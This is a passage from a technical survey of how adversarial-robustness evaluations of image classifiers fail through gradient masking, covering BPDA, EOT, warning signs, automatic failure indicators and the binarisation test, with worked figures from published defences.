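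Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) repairs the attack by treating the two passes differently. The forward pass runs the real defence and gives the real loss. The backward pass replaces the awkward operation with a smooth function that resembles it. Many defences try to clean the image and so return something close to their input, in which case the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. With g for the defence's processing and f for the classifier, the attack uses

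∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

In the rounding example, let the loss be three times the rounded pixel and the step size 0.02:

| Step | Pixel | Rounded pixel | Attack loss | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 3 |

An attack that follows the true gradient stays at a loss of 0.52. The BPDA attack makes progress, but its loss rises in jumps separated by flat stretches, and an evaluator who stopped after step 1 would have mistaken the first flat stretch for convergence. Even without flat stretches, BPDA often needs more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge.

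The stand-in should replace the defence only in the backward pass. If it is also used in the forward pass, the attack optimises against a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

The second of these was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for these discrete inputs, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50 per cent at a budget of 0.031. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump from zero to one, reduced accuracy to 1 per cent at half that budget and to zero at the full budget.

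### Stochastic gradients and EOT

A randomised defence changes something at random each time it runs, such as the size of the image or the set of active neurons. Each backward pass gives the gradient for one random draw, and the gradient for the next draw may point in a different direction. The attack loss therefore fluctuates even when the input doesn't change, and successive gradients have low cosine similarity. The best-so-far loss is also unreliable because it records the luckiest draw, so the evaluator should run the final input through the model again with fresh draws.

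Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over K draws r₁ to r_K of the defence's randomness:

ḡ = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(x, y; rₖ).

Averaging K gradient draws preserves their common direction and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √K. If a pixel's true gradient is 1 and the noise on each draw is normal with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the right sign 63 per cent of the time. This rises to 85 per cent for the average of ten draws and 95 per cent for the average of 25.

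Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random, illustrates the difference. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that took one step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten draws at every step and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode.

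Averaging over a fixed set of draws is not enough, because an attack can reach a high, settled loss on those draws and still fail on a new one. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet image. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8 per cent accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. According to Athalye and colleagues, the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its patterns. EOT with fresh draws reduced accuracy to zero.

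An evaluator attacking a randomised model also has to define a successful attack, since the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten of ten runs, the pruning defence had less than 10 per cent accuracy and the resizing defence had 0 per cent.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

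Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, so the gradient can vanish or explode. A hundred stages that each multiply the gradient by 0.8 reduce it to about two ten-billionths of its size, while a hundred that each multiply it by 1.2 make it about 80 million times larger. The attack's loss curve is flat if the gradient vanishes, whereas an exploding gradient makes the losses erratic or causes the computation to fail.

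Purification defences often have this structure. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers considered it impractical to attack through the whole procedure, and reported 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the procedure and reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

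Another way to repair the gradients is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the defence g leaves unchanged. If a smooth function h produces such images from a code z, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can optimise z through f(h(z)) without differentiating through the long chain of computations in g.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit image with the closest output of a generative network. They found adversarial examples among the network's outputs, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The defence's actual search is imperfect, and it altered the examples enough to stop the attack. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45 per cent of images.

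Some newer purification methods use diffusion models, which are generative networks that remove noise in many small steps. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested one such method, DiffPure, on ImageNet with a ResNet-v2 classifier. PGD left 65.43 per cent accuracy when the attack ignored the purification step and 36.43 per cent when it included EOT. Guesmi and Shafique could not combine BPDA with EOT because backpropagation through the diffusion model needed more memory than they had, so the true accuracy may be well below 36.43 per cent. AutoAttack with EOT left 40.93 per cent, and its failure to beat PGD with EOT is another reason to doubt the evaluation, since AutoAttack is nominally the stronger attack.

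### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly, within the threat model that each original paper had set. The seven figures for defences with obfuscated gradients exclude any additional adversarial training:

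| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Successful attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Shattered | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
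| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | Iterative attacks | 15% |

The count includes the detector, although its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. It failed against adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. The two defences without obfuscation matched their published claims. The claim for cascade adversarial training was only 16 per cent, because its designers had already run a strong attack.

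Masking can also weaken adversarial training, which is supposed to remedy it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80 per cent, which BPDA reduced to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47 per cent. The encoded network had trained against a weaker attack and learned to withstand only that attack.

### Five warning signs

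Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients:

1. **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** In a white-box setting an iterative attack should be strictly stronger. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum.
2. **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and more. If the extra information makes the result worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
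3. **An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100 per cent success.** Such an attacker can replace the image altogether, so no classifier should survive.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** A hundred thousand random points within the budget should not outperform a directed search.
5. **A larger budget does not increase success.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget remains allowed under the larger one.

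Most evaluations already include the results needed to check for these signs. For example, "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported that adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while its own white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent. The transfer attack was therefore more effective than the white-box attack, which is the second sign.

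A sign of masked gradients indicates that the attack is failing but does not identify the cause. A white-box attack with too few steps or a poorly chosen step size may perform worse than a black-box attack even when the model's gradients are not masked. The evaluator should correct those settings first and suspect masking if the sign persists.

### A defence that passes the list

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but several later papers took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. The paper that introduced it reported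 none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the five tests on their own networks.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with five random restarts. For EOT they averaged 25 draws per step. At ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, accuracies were:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD-10 | PGD-10 with EOT |
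|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| Noise in weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise in layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 56.90% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

With one noise strength per layer, the weight noise appears to add almost ten points under ordinary PGD-10. When the attack averages over the noise, the same network does more than six points worse than the noise-free one. Every noisy network that Popovic and colleagues tested did worse than its noise-free counterpart under PGD-10 with EOT, including versions of DeiT-S, a transformer, although EOT used only five draws there. These figures are upper bounds, so they do not establish that the noise does harm, but they remove the evidence that it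 helps.

The warning signs probably don't appear because moderate noise weakens an attack without breaking it. If each pixel moves in the right direction 63 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the attack makes about a quarter of the progress it would with perfect gradient signs. More steps and larger budgets still help, and PGD still beats FGSM, as it does in the table. Every comparison on the list therefore comes out in the expected order, even though all the gradient attacks are too weak. One averaged FGSM step did as much damage to the network in the second row as ten ordinary PGD steps.

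The five signs can therefore reveal masking but cannot rule it out. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list but concede that the longer list may still miss some cases.

### Checking the gradient at a point

A different approach is to test the gradient directly. The evaluator can measure its norm, to see whether it has vanished or exploded, and can compare it with a slope measured by finite differences. For a small distance η and a direction v of length 1, the two sides of

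v · ∇ₓL(x) ≈ [ L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ] ÷ 2η

should be almost equal. A large gap means that the backward pass does not describe the function that the forward pass computes. This catches coding errors and careless stand-ins. It does not catch rounding. At a pixel value of 0.52 with η = 0.001, both the computed gradient and the measured slope of the rounding defence are zero, so the check passes although the gradient is useless.

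Guesmi and Shafique used both checks to argue that their own defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT places one of four small differentiable filters, drawn at random, in front of a fixed classifier. Training makes the gradients computed through different filters point in different directions, so that an attacker who averages over the filters gets a weak signal. On ViT-B/16, a transformer network for ImageNet, the median gradient norm was 1.67, and 90 per cent of the norms lay between 0.44 and 5.72. The median gap between the computed and measured slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008 for three values of η. They concluded that the gradients were informative.

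The reported gap is at least as large as the slope it should be compared with. The directions v were random, and a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. The usual input for this network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has 150,528 dimensions, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of 1.67 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.004, along a random direction. If the gradient had been replaced by zeros, the gap would also have been about 0.004. A more informative check would report the gap as a share of the slope and include the direction of the gradient itself, where the slope should be close to 1.67.

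Even perfect agreement would be evidence only about the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The largest η was a Euclidean distance of 0.01, whereas an attack with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm can move an image of this size by a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. The gradient may be accurate at the starting point but misleading for most of that distance.

Nor does the check establish that the attacker has averaged over enough draws. Guesmi and Shafique varied that number in an appendix, with these accuracies for the same network under PGD:

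| ε (ℓ∞) | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

The paper specifies five draws per step for its BPDA and EOT attacks. At ε = 4/255, increasing the draws from five to 20 lowered accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at the last doubling. An evaluator should double the number of draws, as with the number of steps, until robust accuracy stops falling.

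BPDA helped break earlier defences, but it weakened the attack on DRIFT. Accuracy under PGD was 56.74 per cent with EOT alone and 64.17 per cent with both EOT and BPDA. This is probably because BPDA treats the filters as the identity function when computing gradients, which discards the exact gradients they already have.

### Masking that nobody designed

The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had no defence. They classified small images of ballot bubbles as filled or empty, and were so confident that the wrong label's probability was too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. One filled mark produced logits of 49.218 for the correct label and −48.582 for the other. The probability of the wrong label should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned zero. This made the probability of the correct label exactly 1 and the whole cross-entropy gradient zero.

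A similar mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. The probability of the wrong label was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could still represent. Because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, a gradient scaled by this number can still guide a full-sized step.

Some networks usually had zero gradients. On one ResNet-20, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles in the test. The lower-precision number format that GPUs use for speed can make zero gradients more frequent, but they also occurred with standard 32-bit numbers. Starting from a random point did not reliably help, because the gradient could be zero there too.

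The third and fifth warning signs both appeared when the researchers increased the budget. They compared APGD on cross-entropy with APGD on the margin loss, whose gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. Robust accuracies for two networks trained on ballots with ambiguous marks were:

| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
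| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true accuracy is zero. In the VGG-16 results, the two losses agree closely up to 64/255 and the fault appears only at the largest budget, so an evaluator who tests only one budget could miss it.

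Adversarial training can also produce masking, most abruptly in catastrophic overfitting. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* uses FOSC to detect masking in networks trained with TRADES. A FOSC that stays well above zero through a long run suggests that the gradients keep changing direction. The ballot networks would instead give a FOSC of exactly zero from the start, so an evaluator should be suspicious of both readings.

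### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Several of these checks apply to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026), which trained image classifiers by trial and error. Supervised training computes the loss against the correct label. Here the network draws a label at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes rewarded choices more likely. Half of the time, the program instead picks a label uniformly at random to encourage exploration. The method needed 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for supervised training.

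For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, they reported these accuracies:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, ℓ2, budget 7.0, 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, budget 8/255, 100 steps | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| APGD, targeted | 13.58% | 13.73% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The figures should be compared within each row, because the budgets may differ between attacks. The paper gives a budget of 7.0 for AutoAttack without stating the norm, and the AutoAttack results look much closer to those for ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 than to those for ℓ2 PGD. The advantage is 51 points under one attack and less than three points under each of the others.

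The Square Attack row may not show the effect of that attack alone. In the full results, FAB and targeted APGD have identical figures on all four networks tested. That would happen if the software ran its attacks in sequence and reported the accuracy that remained after each. In that case, 11.96 per cent is the accuracy after all four attacks, and plain reinforcement learning still has almost no advantage in the comparison.

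The attack trajectories explain why ℓ2 PGD did so badly. On the supervised network, the cosine between successive gradients stayed near 0.8 and the gradient norm near 0.6. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine fell to about −0.2 and the norm to about 0.1. Small gradients mean that each step gains little, and unstable directions mean that the steps partly cancel. Zou and colleagues express the cancellation as an identity for the distance R that an attack has moved from the clean input after a number of steps:

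R² = Σᵢ ℓᵢ² + 2 Σ ℓᵢℓⱼ cos θᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers every pair of steps i < j.

Here ℓᵢ is the length of step i and θᵢⱼ is the angle between steps i and j. Ten steps of 0.3 in the same direction cover a distance of 3.0, while ten steps at right angles to each other cover only 0.95. This gives a limit on how far such a run can reduce the margin. The limit applies only to that run, and another attack may take a better route.

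Zou and colleagues ran the same ℓ2 attack on the supervised network and tested the resulting images on the other network. The other network's accuracy was 8.29 per cent on these images, compared with 48.84 per cent when PGD used its own gradients. This is the second warning sign, and Zou and colleagues conclude that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

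Results for different norms can also be checked against each other without running another attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each changes by at most 16/255, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is at most 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.48. Every change allowed at ε = 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore also allowed at ε = 3.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The network trained by reinforcement learning had 4.18 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at ε = 16/255 and 65.52 per cent under ℓ2 PGD at ε = 3.5. If both figures describe the same trained network, the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples for at least 61 per cent of the test images.

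Zou and colleagues also report that a version combining reinforcement learning with TRADES, using FGSM examples at a budget of 3/255, is generally the most robust of their networks. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 36.27 per cent, compared with 24.87 per cent for supervised training with TRADES. The corresponding figures were 32.41 and 19.55 per cent under Square Attack, and 38.49 and 25.08 per cent under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, supervised training with TRADES had the higher accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, at 19.02 per cent compared with 17.95 per cent.

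This advantage on CIFAR-10 has better support than the one for plain reinforcement learning, because it persists across several kinds of attack. But some masking remains. Under the ℓ2 attack with a budget of 7.0, the combined network kept 46.91 per cent accuracy against PGD using the network's own gradients, but only 22.56 per cent against examples transferred from the supervised network with TRADES. Zou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that such an attack might reveal further weaknesses.

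## Using automatic failure indicators and tests with a known answer

The checks in the previous section depend on an evaluator who already suspects a fault. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turn several of these checks into six indicators that a program computes from the attack trajectory and a few extra runs of the model. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model and check whether the attack finds it.

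Either tool can miss a failed evaluation or flag a sound one. Pintor and colleagues chose cautious thresholds because they consider a miss far more harmful than a false alarm.

### What the six indicators measure

Each indicator gives a yes or no for a single input:

| Indicator | Fires when | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Shattered gradients or numerical instability | BPDA |
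| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10 per cent or more very close to the input | Random or very rough loss surface | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the model at some step but returned an input that does not | Error in the attack code | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1 per cent of the total rise in loss came in the last ten steps | Too few steps, or steps too small | More steps or larger ones |
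| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | The attack is stuck in a flat or poor region | A different loss |

To measure instability, the program draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the input x and compares the loss at each point xᵢ with the loss at x:

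V = average of |L(x) − L(xᵢ)| ÷ L(x), capped at 1.

If the loss is 0.50 at the input and differs by 0.06 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.12 and the indicator fires. Averaged over ten inputs, V was 1.00 for a defence that transforms images at random and 0.41 for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. It was below 0.04 for the other seven models, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. However, dividing by L(x) could cause false alarms on very confident models. If the loss is 0.0001 at the input and 0.0002 nearby, V is 1, although such a small difference is not evidence of a rough surface.

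Pintor and colleagues traced silent success to the PGD code in four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Cinà and colleagues later found the same fault in many attack implementations. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests. When it fails to fool the first model, it returns the clean image, so the second model is never tested on the altered image that might have fooled it.

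### The incomplete-optimisation formula

Pintor and colleagues write their attacks as minimisation. For a loss that the attack maximises, let Bₜ be the best-so-far loss after step t of an n-step run. The indicator measures how much of the total rise came in the last ten steps:

D = (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀) ÷ (Bₙ − B₀).

Suppose the best-so-far loss starts at 0.10, reaches 1.60 at step 90 and ends at 1.63 at step 100. Then D = 0.03 ÷ 1.53, or about 2 per cent. The attack was still making progress when it stopped, and D is above the 1 per cent threshold, so the indicator flags the run.

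A much worse attack can pass this check. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.11 by step 5 and then stays flat until step 100, D is zero because the loss doesn't change in the last ten steps. Like the doubling test, the indicator gives the same result whether the attack has reached a peak or is stuck. The other indicators may still flag such a run, for example if the attack fails even without a perturbation budget.

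When an attack has no gradient to follow, the loss doesn't change and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Pintor and colleagues report D as zero for defensive distillation, whose gradients vanish, so this indicator failed to flag one of the worst evaluations they tested.

Short runs cause the opposite problem. In a PGD-10 run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 1 whenever the loss has risen at all. An attack that reached the worst allowed input at step 2 would get the same score as one that was still climbing at step 10. For ensemble diversity, a defence originally tested with ten steps, D is 1 on every image. That original evaluation was too short, but the indicator would have flagged any ten-step run in which the loss rose. For short runs, an evaluator should reduce the window below ten steps or run the attack for longer.

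### The order of use

Pintor and colleagues first check the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten random inputs. If either indicator detects a problem on any input, the evaluator fixes it before attacking the full test set, because an attack with useless gradients would waste computation.

After the full attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, makes the repairs, and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. The evaluator runs the unconstrained attack last, again on ten inputs, and only if the full attack is still failing for no known reason.

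The first four repairs are easy to apply, although BPDA and EOT involve some choices. The last two are harder because the evaluator must work out what the attack leaves out or where it gets stuck. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are hard to automate.

Testing ten inputs is enough to find a fault that affects the whole model, but it can easily miss one that affects only some inputs. If a fault affects 5 per cent of images, ten random images will contain no example of it 60 per cent of the time. For a fault that affects 20 per cent of images, the figure is 11 per cent.

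### What the repairs achieved

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences. For each, they repeated the original attack, ran APGD with two losses, and then ran a repaired version of the original attack. The accuracies that remained were:

| Defence | Main indicators for the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
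| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
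| JPEG compression, transfer attack | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues repaired some attacks with simple changes. For ensemble diversity, they increased the number of steps from 10 to 100. For distillation, they attacked the logits directly to avoid the saturated probabilities. Turning a Weakness into a Strength detects adversarial inputs by measuring how much the model's decision changes nearby. Its designers had attacked it with a version of PGD that omitted the sign function, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. Restoring the sign function and doubling the steps from 50 to 100 reduced its accuracy by 76 points.

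Other repairs needed more judgement. Deep neural rejection adds an extra label for suspicious inputs, and the original attack sometimes got stuck on inputs given that label, so the repaired attack avoids it. For JPEG compression, Pintor and colleagues used BPDA and replaced an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary with PGD, which searches for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. These inputs are more likely to remain misclassified after compression.

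The results also give a reason to check the indicators when using APGD. Against distillation, APGD with cross-entropy did slightly worse than the original attack. With DLR, it left 68 per cent accuracy on a defence that the repaired attack reduced to 1 per cent. Against k-winners-take-all, both versions left about three to four times as much accuracy as the repaired attack, because neither averaged over the rough loss surface.

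Each figure comes from only 100 test images, so one image changes the accuracy by one percentage point. For JPEG compression, the paper's text gives a final accuracy of 0.01 per cent, which is impossible with 100 images; the results table has 0.01, or one image. Sampling error is too small to explain the large drops in accuracy, but it matters for the accuracy that remains. If the model still classifies 9 of 100 images correctly, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy under that attack runs from about 5 to 16 per cent.

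Two indicators still fired on k-winners-take-all after the repairs, which suggests that a better attack could lower its robust accuracy below 9 per cent. They were probably correct, since RobustBench lists an adaptive evaluation that reduced robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent on a different network with the same defence.

The indicators also worked outside image classification. On MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, they flagged unavailable gradients and silent success in an evaluation where the model kept 26 per cent accuracy. They flagged no failures on a linear detector of Android malware that kept 58 per cent accuracy when the attacker could add five objects to an app. This result is reassuring because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the attack reduced accuracy to zero when the attacker could add 25 objects.

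However, this test favours the indicators. Pintor and colleagues deliberately chose image defences with faulty evaluations, most of which other researchers had already broken, and used the same models to set the two thresholds. The indicators did not flag the evaluations of an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, but two sound image evaluations are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

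### Six published models and a possible false alarm

In a larger test, Pintor and colleagues used APGD to attack six published models trained to be robust. The unconstrained-attack indicator fired on all six, and the researchers concluded that all these evaluations were unreliable.

The indicator checks for the third warning sign in the list by Athalye and colleagues, an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. Such an attack has certainly failed as a search. Whether the accuracy measured within the normal budget is too high is a separate question. Later results give some evidence on this. The table compares the figures of Pintor and colleagues with those on RobustBench in April 2026, using ranges where RobustBench lists several versions of a model:

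| Model | Unconstrained failures out of 10 (cross-entropy, DLR) | Lower accuracy of the two APGD attacks | RobustBench, AutoAttack | RobustBench, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 10, 10 | 90% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Carmon | 4, 3 | 55% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag | 4, 4 | 57% | 57.14% | 57.14% |
| Wu | 4, 3 | 59% | 56.17–60.04% | 56.17–60.04% |
| Ding | 2, 2 | 47% | 41.44% | 41.44% |
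| Rebuffi | 4, 5 | 64% | 56.66–66.58% | 56.66–66.56% |

The "best known" column includes results from other attacks when they are lower than AutoAttack's. For four of the five listed models, no other attack on record has lowered AutoAttack's figure. For the fifth, by Rebuffi and colleagues, the largest reduction across five versions is 0.06 points.

This record is incomplete because it depends on researchers submitting their results, but it does include recent attacks. On another leaderboard, RobustBench credits the best known result for the top model to MALT, a 2024 attack that lowered the AutoAttack figure by 0.01 points. According to its abstract, another attack, A³, yields lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 widely used models. The true values may therefore be somewhat below those in the table. A large gap is less likely, because in tests by Scionis and colleagues,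 large ensembles of newer attacks did not beat AutoAttack on average at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives more direct evidence. It reports PGD runs without a perturbation budget on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including models from Carmon, Sehwag and Wu, and the attack reduced those three to 0.0 per cent accuracy. Their gradients can therefore lead an attack to adversarial examples, so the alarms for these models look false. The earlier failures probably came from the way Pintor and colleagues ran the unconstrained attack.

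The case of Rebuffi is similar, though without a second unconstrained test. AutoAttack reduced Ding's accuracy by 5.6 points more than the better of the two APGD attacks did. The standard error for a sample of 100 images is about 5 points, so this difference does not show whether the APGD evaluation was too weak. The alarm for Stutz is probably correct, because all 20 unconstrained attacks failed and an accuracy of 90 per cent would be 16 points above the highest best-known value on the leaderboard.

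It is unclear why the unconstrained attack failed on sound models. One possible cause is that the attack could not move pixels far enough, since the indicator removes the budget but keeps the attack's step size and number of steps. In the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, ten steps of 0.003 could move a pixel by at most 0.030, so removing the budget of 0.031 made no difference. An evaluator can rule out this cause by choosing a step size and number of steps whose product is at least 1, the full range of a pixel.

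The unconstrained attack can also fail to reveal a faulty evaluation. In the tests by Gomes, it reduced the accuracy of feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, to 0.0 per cent, as it should for a sound model. But within a budget of 8/255, PGD left accuracy at 67.5 per cent, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0 per cent. An unconstrained attack can escape a region that traps it under the normal budget.

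Pintor and colleagues state that a stronger attack may still lower robust accuracy when no indicator fires. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

All six indicators look for symptoms of failure. The binarisation test of Zimmermann and colleagues checks the attack on a problem with a known answer. For each test image, the evaluator builds a new classifier with two labels:

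1. Draw many random points well inside the budget around the clean image, and one point at a corner of the allowed region. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999 inner points.
2. Pass all the points through the original network except for its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the clean image and the inner points one label and the corner point the other. It must separate them perfectly; otherwise the evaluator skips the image.
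4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image.

The corner point is now an adversarial example because it lies within the budget and has a different label from the clean image. The attack isn't given this point but should be able to find it or another adversarial example. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. Most of the network is unchanged, so any masking in its earlier layers should hinder the attack in the test as it does in the real evaluation.

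The test's difficulty depends on where the new layer puts the boundary between the labels. Suppose the closest inner point has a score of 0 and the planted point a score of 1. Any cut-off in between separates them, but a cut-off of 0.5 leaves many more adversarial examples than one of 0.999. Zimmermann and colleagues put the boundary at 0.999 on this scale.

The test's baseline is random search within the budget. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong. The recommended procedure starts with the hardest version of the test and makes it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An evaluator could make the test so easy that a weak attack passes, so the score means little without the random baseline.

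A CIFAR-10 defence by Mustafa and colleagues shows the value of a hard test. The original PGD attack left the network with 32.32 per cent accuracy, APGD with 8.16 per cent and FAB with 0.71 per cent. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by moving the boundary closer to the planted point, the success rates of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB still succeeded on every image.

### Results and misses of the binarisation test

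Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. Stronger attacks had broken or would break all 13 defences, so every original evaluation was faulty, and 11 of the 13 evaluations failed the test.

Two of the 11 defences were still unbroken at the time, so for these the test had to predict a failure. The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. This low score prompted Zimmermann and colleagues to examine the code, and they found that the network's normalisation statistics kept changing during the attack. Freezing these statistics and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

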